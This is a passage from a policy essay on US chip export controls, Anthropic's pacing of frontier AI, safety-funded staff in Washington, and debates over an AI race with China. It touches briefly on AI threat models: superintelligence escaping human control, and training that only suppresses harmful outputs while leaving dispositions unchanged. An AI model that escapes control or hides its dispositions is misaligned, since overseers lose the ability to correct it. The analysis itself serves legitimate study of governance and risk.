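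Anthropic then did slow down a little. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was now moving more than 100 others. It also built restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

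Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of the 6–12 month lead that he estimated American models had over Chinese ones. This is evidence that a leader will give up some of its lead for safety, but it is weaker because part of the work protected Anthropic's trade secrets, which the company would want to protect anyway.

Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training each frontier model, it would not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He supposed that six more generations of models might follow once AI was fully improving itself. Six waiting periods would total 84 days, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei had said would help.

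The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the United States was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and thought the lead was probably larger than Amodei claimed. But he reported that evaluators were not getting everything an employee would, because the companies had intellectual property to protect.

Each American company's nearest rivals are other American companies, often only a few months ahead or behind. Export controls don't change that gap. If Anthropic stops for six months, it has much more to fear from OpenAI than from DeepSeek. The controls help only if the American companies slow down together, which would probably take a law or at least the government's permission, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest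 Test* that President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

ChinaTalk argues that a joint American slowdown would set American developers back less than people assume. In IFP's calculation, 16 times the computing power produces a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so if the relationship is steady, each doubling adds a little over three months. A rule that halved every American developer's computing power would therefore shorten their lead by about three months, and they would still be ahead. The writer also considers a rule that makes companies hold back finished models for testing. If Chinese developers get about six months of their progress from American models, a six-month delay in release would slow them by roughly as much.

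This second rule would preserve the lead better but do less for safety, because companies could keep using unreleased models to build new ones, which is the process Amodei most wanted to slow.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a related argument about ordinary regulation. It suggests that the next requests from safety advocates, outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, might add another 1% or so to the burden of current bills, and says that most people who discuss a complete pause want one that binds China too. If these estimates are about right, the American lead is already long enough for far more safety work than anyone has done with it. Tighter chip controls would extend a lead that companies have hardly used for safety, so this argument for them depends on a future government or company being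 more willing to use it that way.

### Fewer developers, and who controls them

Keeping China short of chips might also help by reducing the number of parties who have to agree to a slowdown. *America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model, and examines whether that country could slow progress by itself. If it could, only a handful of companies under one legal system would have to agree. The government could inspect their offices and punish those that cheated. A treaty with China would need similar checks between two states that spy on each other and protect their military secrets.

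Chip controls also make inspection easier. As long as few organisations can assemble the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model, inspectors have few places to visit.

How long this advantage lasts depends on how far Chinese models trail American ones. If they are seven to nine months behind, and Chinese progress would slow without new American models to copy, the United States could probably pause development for a few months without a treaty. A two-year pause would give Chinese developers time to catch up. The United States would then need China to sign an agreement that kept China behind, after years of denying it the chips it wanted. China would be more likely to sign if it thought it had something to gain.

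Having few developers also concentrates power, a danger Toner has raised about safety policies of this kind. A company or government that alone controls very capable AI may be careful about accidents but still use it to dominate everyone else. Amodei has acknowledged part of this problem. In January 2026 he ranked AI companies just below authoritarian governments as a source of risk, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He noted that they control large data centres, know best how to use their models, and can influence tens or hundreds of millions of people.

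In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubted that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Such a company can sincerely want safety and also benefit from rules that preserve its lead.

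These worries show that it matters who leads in AI as well as how long the lead is. Someone who mainly fears that AI will escape human control has reason to want as few developers as possible, while someone who mainly fears what people will do with obedient AI has reason to want several, under strong legal limits. But the worries do not show that China should have the chips. Equally capable AI might let China restrain the United States, but it would also give an autocracy the means to monitor its whole population, which is the outcome Anthropic gives as its reason for wanting democracies to lead.

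### Leverage, hostility and the risk of war

The 2022 controls used up much of the leverage that Khan and Flynn had wanted to keep by selling China chips. By 2026, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. This could help Huawei over time, according to Epoch AI, because Chinese developers who have to use its chips find faults in its software. Huawei's engineers can then fix those faults and learn what the next chip should do.

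Epoch thinks this process has barely begun, and that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can get it. Washington therefore keeps some leverage. It can no longer do much by threatening to stop sales, but it can offer to resume them, and China's severe shortage makes that offer more valuable. Epoch forecasts that the shortage will last until at least 2030, which would give the United States several years to try to exchange chips for a safety agreement, if it wants one.

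The controls also affect how China receives American safety proposals. Alberto reports that after Amodei's September essay, the state-run newspaper Global Times called his plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from governing the technology. The accusation was easy to make because Amodei had asked China to cooperate on safety in an essay that also supported withholding chips from China, though the newspaper might have condemned any plan from an American company.

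In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei's support for export controls but thought that aggressively adversarial rhetoric about China was unlikely to lead to good outcomes. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* is more critical of the whole policy. It traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of regulating AI through the computing power it needs. It also objects to the idea that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins everything, a belief that gives governments little reason to share or to wait.

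In September 2026, despite the hostility between the two countries, the White House and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The chip controls had then been in place for nearly four years. The hotline is a modest step, and China had its own reasons to want it, but it is evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that chip controls make any agreement on AI impossible.

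In the 2013 race model, the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity. If, for example, chip controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.75, safety would stay at 0.4. Safety would improve to 0.5 if enmity rose only to 0.6, and fall to 0.3 if enmity rose to 1.

The model leaves out war. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepted that the United States could not simply stop developing AI while China continued, but asked how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. If Chinese leaders believed, rightly or wrongly, that American AI would soon make their armed forces useless, they might act before that happened by sabotaging data centres, blockading Taiwan or starting a war.

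Clare asked in 2022 whether cutting trade ties makes war more likely, and the question matters most for Taiwan. TSMC's factories there supply Nvidia, and a war could destroy them. China would lose less from their destruction if it were already unable to buy their best chips, and might even gain, because its rivals would lose more. This is a reason to expect the controls to raise the risk of war somewhat. But China's leaders have wanted Taiwan for decades for reasons unrelated to chips, and they would lose much more in a war than access to TSMC. Even a small increase in the chance of a war between nuclear powers could outweigh the benefit of several extra months for safety research, particularly if the companies use only a few weeks of that time for it.

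## 2023–2024: press scrutiny of safety-funded staff in government

From 2022, funders who feared an AI catastrophe helped pay for staff in Congress, in federal agencies and in the think tanks that advise both. Such staff matter because a policy paper has little effect unless someone in government has time to read it and knows what to do with it. In October 2023, Politico published Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Over the following year, other journalists and a Republican senator asked whose interests these advisers served.

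Bordelon wrote mainly about rules for American AI companies. But several of the people and organisations in his article also worked on export controls, and the same complaints apply to that work.

### The Horizon fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, pays people with technical knowledge to work for a year or two in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Its co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, had worked at CSET. Open Philanthropy gave nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, told Bordelon that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as its consultants, and that the funder took no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows.

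Horizon has since found other donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave $11.8 million of that. Another $6.5 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from wealthy technology donors, so outsiders cannot easily tell who gave it.

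Neither Horizon nor its donors assign fellows to offices. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) explains that fellows decide which hosts to approach, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Most fellows get several offers. Horizon's influence comes earlier, when it decides which fellows to accept and what to teach them.

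Horizon and Open Philanthropy said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 saying the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect a particular worldview. An interest in catastrophic risks was probably an advantage for early applicants, but there is no evidence that it was required.

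By October 2023, Horizon fellows worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators leading the Senate's AI work under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Another fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI, worked in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office while the senator was preparing a plan to license AI developers. Others worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. Fortune's newsletter described this influence as covert (Fortune 2023), although Bordelon had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website.

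The fellows' influence is harder to establish. Open Philanthropy had advertised that the fellows would help draft legislation and educate members of Congress. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's office said its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had little to do with AI. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan.

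At least two fellows worked on export controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon's profiles describe one who supported the controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who studied at BIS how the controls might reduce combined AI and biological risks. Both received offers to stay in government. The newspaper also noted that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow before introducing a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority for the best chips. His office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill, and the timing alone is weak evidence of the fellow's involvement.

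Horizon told the Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that host offices decide what fellows do. The newspaper counted nine placements with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. A source close to Horizon said some fellows were sceptical of export controls.

Outside money had funded congressional staff before. TechCongress, which a former House staffer modelled on a fellowship for health professionals, has placed 140 technology experts in Congress, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Horizon was more exposed to criticism because much of its early money came from one funder with strong views on the subject its fellows worked on.

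### Grants to RAND and other think tanks

Open Philanthropy also funded research at think tanks that officials already trusted. RAND, which Matheny ran after leaving the White House, received $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on AI risks and $10 million in May for biosecurity, and Matheny could decide how to spend the money. CNAS received several grants, including one in 2020 for the work of Paul Scharre, who later called for licensing advanced AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy* announced a project on why chips were still getting past export controls and how agencies could enforce them better. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that most of the well-funded AI policy groups that had recently opened in the capital had links to effective altruism.

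RAND told Bordelon that its rules prevent any funder from influencing its findings, and CSET told him it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations.

Bordelon's best evidence of quiet advocacy was an email from Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House. On 19 April 2023, Alstott sent a detailed proposal for licensing AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He wrote that it was not a RAND report and that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted discretion because the proposal was not final.

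Dozens of staff members had seen a plan for regulating an industry that the public could not see, so critics who did not know about it could hardly dispute it, although circulating a draft is normal in Washington.

### Officials on loan and the case of Ben Buchanan

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a university or non-profit lend an employee to a federal agency and keep that person on its payroll. Agencies use it to get specialists they could not easily hire. They do not have to report these loans to the government's personnel office. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, complained about this in the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*.

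Other funders had drawn criticism for such arrangements before safety funders did. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) discusses a Politico report that Eric Schmidt's philanthropy had indirectly paid staff in the White House science office while Schmidt had large investments in AI companies.

The best-documented case of a safety-funded organisation lending staff to the government is Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. In 2026 the Washington Examiner established through a freedom of information request that Matheny had brought Buchanan into the White House under the Act to work on AI policy. Buchanan helped restrict chip exports to China, and the news site Semafor called him "one of the key architects" of that effort. Like Khan and Matheny, he was a CSET researcher who could have influenced the October 2022 rules from inside the government, and there is more direct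 evidence of what he did there than of what they did.

The newspaper also reported a charge that the arrangement was a conflict of interest. Moskovitz, whose money funded CSET, had invested in Anthropic around the time Buchanan joined the government, and Anthropic later supported the export controls. But the documents weaken part of this charge. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers ultimately paid him. Anthropic's letter urging the government to keep the controls dates from 2025 and is not evidence that the company wanted them in 2022 or that Buchanan was acting for it.

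Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He noted that Trump had used the same Act to hire AI experts. The Examiner conceded that donors often choose to support people who already agree with them. That seems the most likely explanation here, and it is also the hardest kind of influence to regulate, because nobody has to give or take instructions. The public learned the details of the loan at least four years after it began.

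### RAND and Biden's executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023), a long list of instructions to federal agencies about AI. Section 4 required companies developing the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety test results. The rules applied at first to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any developer was then known to have used. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters. The order did not require a licence to train these models or operate these clusters.

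RAND helped to write the executive order on AI, though accounts differ on how much. Cruz set out the evidence in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Days before the signing, Matheny had said that RAND was assisting the White House. A RAND spokesman later described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico then reported that Alstott and others had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress in September 2023. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, which does not rule out a large role for his staff.

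Matheny claimed more influence for RAND in private than in public. According to the Washington Examiner, he told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action due the following week. BIS had just tightened the chip controls. His remark is evidence that safety researchers continued to influence China policy after 2022, although as RAND's head he had reason to describe its work as influential.

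Cruz presented RAND's part in the order as a plot against free speech and innovation. He pointed to RAND's earlier government contracts on misinformation and to a speech in which Vice President Harris listed disinformation among the threats from AI. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic; its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. The order required companies to report their safety tests, which is very different from telling them what their AI may say.

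The accusation was easy to make because Biden had put the reporting rules in the same order as measures on discrimination, disinformation and jobs. Republicans who might have accepted reports on dangerous models had to take a position on the whole order, which a Democratic president had signed a year before an election. *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024), in the conservative magazine The Federalist, attacked the appointment of Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, to the government's new AI Safety Institute as part of an "infiltration" by effective altruists. In November 2024, Cruz also asked the Justice Department whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Dafoe had led at Oxford, should have registered as a foreign agent, according to FedScoop.

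In April 2024, two of RAND's own researchers warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. Trump revoked it on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued. An order he signed three days later, reprinted in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order.

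The October 2022 chip controls were as easy to repeal as the reporting rules, since BIS had issued the controls without a vote in Congress. Trump later loosened the chip controls but did not abolish them. Many Republicans who did not care about AI safety supported them to hold China back, while the reporting rules had few supporters outside the administration that wrote them.

### Bankman-Fried's money and Flynn's campaign

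The movement already had partisan associations before Biden signed the order. In 2016 Moskovitz gave $20 million to help defeat Trump. Bankman-Fried was one of the largest donors to Democrats in the 2022 elections, with about $40 million in disclosed contributions. After FTX collapsed, he claimed to have given Republicans about as much through groups that do not name their donors. If true, this would make him less partisan than he appeared, but hardly more trustworthy, since he had hidden the donations.

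Bankman-Fried also backed Carrick Flynn, who had written CSET's 2020 recommendations on export controls. Flynn ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 as a Democrat, campaigning mostly on preventing pandemics. A political committee that Bankman-Fried funded spent more than $10 million to support him, an extraordinary amount for a House primary. Flynn lost heavily. Although his 2020 paper was not partisan, his campaign gave a good example to anyone who wanted to describe effective altruism as a Democratic donor network. The Federalist introduced effective altruism to readers as the movement Bankman-Fried had popularised. By 2026 the Trump administration was attacking the movement for spreading AI "doom", as Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.

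Open Philanthropy's funding may have added to the imbalance. After the 2024 election, Muehlhauser, who led its work on AI policy, acknowledged that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. He said that Open Philanthropy recommended such projects to other donors, and that promising proposals were scarcer than money. Some effective altruists replied that few people would start a conservative AI safety group if they knew the largest donor might not fund it. Both explanations could be true, since discouraging potential founders would lead to fewer proposals.

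### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas and his case for quiet work

Muehlhauser had already published the policies he favoured. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), he listed measures that he guessed would reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. He gave them as personal opinions and disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board without pay or shares. Five of the twelve would control advanced models or the computing power behind them:

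| Idea | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Software export controls | Restrict exports of the most capable models to any country, and limit some online access |
| Security features on chips | Let governments check compliance, limit how chips connect, or shut them down remotely |
| Chip tracking | Record where advanced chips are, and require a licence to assemble large clusters |
| Licences for developers | Require permission to build the most capable models |
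| Emergency shutdown | Fit large clusters with a power switch that does not depend on a network |

The others included independent safety tests, stricter information security, and an exemption from competition law for companies cooperating on safety. Companies would probably need that exemption to slow down jointly. The software controls departed from Flynn's 2020 advice.

He left the existing chip controls off the list because he saw arguments on both sides. But he thought they might be needed alongside his other ideas, since withholding chipmaking machines from China helps keep a single supply chain for advanced chips, on which governments could later impose safety rules. Khan and Flynn had left this long-term use of chokepoints out of their papers.

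Muehlhauser was also less interested in winning a race than the witnesses CSET had sent to Congress. He had once weakly favoured the subsidies for American chip factories that Khan and Matheny requested, but now weakly expected them to do more harm than good because they might bring dangerous AI sooner. He thought AI needed global regulation, and that America could achieve it by acting first and then persuading other countries, as it had with the 2022 controls. That precedent is limited, because Washington had persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to help restrict China, and it would be much harder to persuade China to restrict itself.

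In later comments to other effective altruists, Muehlhauser defended working mostly out of public view. He agreed that lack of political will was the greatest obstacle to reducing AI risk, and wanted people who expected catastrophe to argue loudly for their view. But he thought public argument would have limited effect while the evidence was unclear and AI had killed few people. He believed most of the concrete progress had come from a few dozen people who worked for years behind the scenes. His tentative list of their achievements included government AI safety institutes, companies' own safety policies, and the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

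This is about as close as a leading funder has come to claiming credit for the export controls. Muehlhauser's opinion carries some weight because he knew many of the people involved, but he also had an incentive to believe the work he paid for had succeeded.

### Expertise, accountability and the appearance of capture

Congress did need expert help. Zwetsloot told Bordelon that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them, and that he hoped programmes like Horizon would become unnecessary. The shortage remained three years later, when Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, which trains conservative staff, said in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* that it was worst on the right. Company briefings fill much of the gap. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google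 spent $16.5 million, while the grants recorded for Horizon averaged about $10 million a year from 2022 to 2024.

A congressional office without its own expert is at a disadvantage on subjects like export controls. Nvidia can explain any chip rule in detail, but it loses sales if the rule is strict. A fellow who understands the chips and has no stake in Nvidia is useful to a senator, and one who does good work for two years will earn a degree of trust that an outside campaigner rarely gets.

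Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. Because of Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, he saw the arrangement as the AI industry placing its own staff in Congress. Those ties included Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board and Matheny's place on the trust that oversees the company, though RAND said Matheny had no financial interest in it.

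The financial version of this complaint is weaker than it looks. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropy. The network and Anthropic also sometimes wanted different policies. Matheny and Alstott promoted licensing in 2023, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". OpenAI's Sam Altman did support licensing, and Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that it would entrench the leading companies. Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden those same companies. Both could be right, since a licence can cost a large company money and still keep smaller ones out.

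Open Philanthropy had an interest in policy even if it did not expect to make money from it. It wanted Washington to take catastrophic risks more seriously, and it funded people who were likely to agree. Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's AI Bill of Rights, thought this would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Venkatasubramanian feared that Congress would have patience for only one attempt at AI legislation.

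David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned with disclosure. He asked people to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through an apparently independent foundation. Horizon listed its fellows, but a visitor meeting one in a senator's office might not have known where the fellow's salary came from. Publishing the name of everyone on an outside payroll, along with the original donor, would meet Skaggs's objection with few drawbacks. It would not satisfy Stretton, who wanted to keep such fellows from working on AI at all. In 2023, that restriction would have left several senators without the person in their office who knew the most about AI.

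## 2024–2025: the case for winning the race, and the case against it

Muehlhauser believed that quiet work by a few dozen people had done more than public argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI and before that for Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, instead made his case in public. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AI far more capable than people was only a few years away and that the United States had to build it before China did.

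Some safety researchers had avoided saying this for years because they thought it could start a race. Aschenbrenner expected China's leaders to notice AI's importance anyway as the technology became more capable and made more money.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, he extended growth trends in computing power, spending and algorithmic efficiency to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) by about 2027. He meant AI that could take over any job a person can do remotely. He expected such AI to speed up AI research and lead to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than any human, about a year later.

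The chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, starts with the claim that whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to defeat everyone else. Aschenbrenner's main example was the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20–30 years ahead in technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000–50,000. With billions of automated scientists and engineers, he argued, a country could make a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

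Aschenbrenner thought such a lead could overcome even nuclear deterrence. Better sensors might locate submarines, swarms of tiny drones might disable missiles before launch, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. Although the Gulf War is good evidence that a large gap in weapons matters, it is poor evidence that AI could open one in two years, since somebody still has to build, test and deploy the weapons. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that such obstacles could slow progress but thought the advantage would still be decisive.

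He also warned against assuming China was out of contention. SMIC could already make chips at 7 nm, the generation Nvidia had used for its A100 processor, and he estimated the same performance cost China two or three times as much. He thought China could afford that, because making the processor itself accounted for less than 5% of Nvidia's price. Electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and in a decade China had built roughly as much generating capacity as the United States had in total. American companies led in algorithms, but their security was so poor that Chinese spies could steal finished models as well as the key ideas, some of which a person could explain in an hour's phone call.

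Aschenbrenner called the number of chips China could make a critical open question, and Epoch's estimates of Huawei's output suggest that he overestimated it. He had noticed that China's AI chips still used Western high-bandwidth memory, which nobody restricted until Washington did so six months later. His warning about copying has held up better, since Chinese developers appear to have gained a good deal from distilling American models.

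Aschenbrenner feared that a Chinese victory would lead to a dictatorship that could never end. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse orders or join a coup, but robots could be perfectly obedient, and AI could watch every citizen for signs of dissent. He wrote that because he did not know what the right values were, he wanted to preserve societies that could discover and correct their mistakes.

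His argument about safety was closer to earlier work by safety researchers. Like Armstrong and colleagues in 2013, he thought a close race would force both sides to abandon caution. A two-year lead would let the United States stop for six months at a critical point, or give much of its computing power to alignment research, but a two-month lead would leave no time for either.

Aschenbrenner considered a safety treaty fanciful. The arms agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of nuclear warheads, so a country that secretly built a few more would have gained little. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that cheats on an AI treaty could win outright. He therefore wanted to offer China a deal only once America was clearly going to win. China would accept limits on dangerous AI in return for a share of the benefits and a promise that America would not interfere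 in its affairs.

That would be a dangerous time to make the offer, because Chinese leaders who could see they were about to lose would have to trust a country that could soon break its promise without fear of punishment. Aschenbrenner saw part of the problem. He hoped the deal would head off last-ditch attacks, and he admitted in a footnote that everyone would have a big incentive to disable rival data centres before someone pulled irreversibly ahead. He also noted that Taiwan watchers expected China to be ready to invade the island by 2027, the same year he forecast for AGI.

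### A coalition of democracies

In October 2024 Amodei made a similar proposal in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it (the "carrot"). He compared this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually prefer accepting the same terms to fighting a stronger opponent. He hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies seemed to have won.

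Tegmark (2024) reports in *The Hopium Wars* that Amodei and RAND called this strategy an "entente". The main difference from Aschenbrenner's plan is that Aschenbrenner would bargain with China near the end, while Amodei would start with other countries and approach China only once it had few allies. In both plans, China would eventually have to choose between accepting America's terms and facing a military it could not match.

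Tarun Chhabra, who had moved from the White House to Anthropic, argued in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* (September 2025) that America should seek a large lead. He said that even someone who thought it only 60% or 70% likely that AI would become transformative within three years should want to prepare, and that America "shouldn't try to make this a close race". He rejected calls to return to the old policy of staying just a couple of generations ahead, saying that America and its allies had never offered the Soviet Union such terms and that the idea became popular after 1991, when the United States had no major rival preparing to fight it.

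### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an early recipient of Moskovitz and Tuna's AI grants. He accepted much of what Aschenbrenner and Amodei said about how powerful AGI would be but disagreed about who would control it. He wrote that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he called the competition to build AGI a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes.

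This follows if people learn to build AGI before they learn to control it, which Tegmark thought highly likely. He had studied AI safety at MIT since 2017 and saw no credible plan for controlling a system smarter than its makers. He argued that most of what companies called alignment trained language models to avoid saying harmful things but did not change what they were disposed to do. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with other software, and research on controlling such combinations had barely begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He would not believe a company that claimed to have a secret one, because even a company that lost the race would want the winner's AI to be under control, and so would have reason to publish its plan.

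He also thought the entente would create the competitor it was meant to defeat, because China would almost certainly respond in kind if the West openly pursued superiority, and both would cut corners.

Tegmark recommended building "tool AI" instead of AGI. People can control tool AI and use it for specific purposes, such as designing drugs or driving cars. He proposed that each country set safety standards for AI, as it already does for medicines and aircraft. He noted that American regulators require a jet engine's failure rate to be below 0.0001% per hour, and he wanted AGI developers to meet numerical standards too. Nobody could sell AGI until its developer met them, and the rules would also cover the development of systems that might be uncontrollable. He expected the United States and China to adopt such rules out of self-interest, then harmonise them and press other countries to follow.

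The comparison with medicines overlooks how far harm from AI could spread. A country that approves a dangerous drug mostly harms its own patients, so its neighbours can set their own standards without worrying much about it. If one country's uncontrolled AI could harm everyone, each government has to care about the most careless developer anywhere. Tegmark's plan therefore depends on Chinese leaders fearing loss of control as much as he does, and acting on that fear before they have a treaty or inspections. Tegmark quoted a film in which a computer concludes that "the only winning move is not to play". A reader replied that the winning move was an agreement, which is harder because both sides have to make it.

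Another reader thought the dispute was about whether people should worry more about losing control of AI or about permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who thinks that AI can probably be controlled, and that China's government would probably misuse it, has good reason to support the entente. Tegmark started from the opposite estimate, and his evidence was his knowledge of the field rather than a measurement anyone could check.

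### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of Oxford made a case against racing to build superintelligence that did not rely on an estimate of how hard AI is to control. They granted the two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive. They then argued that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

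The most immediate danger is war. If an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear forces, Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to stop it before it was finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres, hoping to avoid nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman found three ways America might escape this danger. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. America might keep its own project secret, which is unlikely given the size of the data centres. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be too close to leave America the safety margin that justified racing.

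Espionage makes the problem worse. If spies can steal the project's research, China will keep up and America will gain little, but if they can't, China has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about AI races in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, because players in a game do not risk their own cities, but their argument does not depend on it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

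Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI could give one country a decisive military advantage, the risk of losing control of it would also be higher. If AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to respond, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap. Such a leap would leave researchers the least time to develop new methods of control. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be the worst kind to lose control of.

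Even an obedient superintelligence could threaten the democracy that built it, because the few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over their own courts, army and voters that their country had over China. Amodei later raised this danger himself. In a 38-page sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*, quoted by Axios in January 2026, he doubted whether our political systems are mature enough for such power. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he proposed new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment, and worried that a handful of people might operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. But he also wanted democracies to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese official who read that would find it harder to believe Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference.

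Katzke and Futerman concluded that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back as long as it believes the other will. They illustrated it with made-up scores:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| US races | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

If China holds back, the United States scores 10 by also holding back and only 2 by racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing would be the better choice whatever China did, and both countries would end up worse off than if both had held back.

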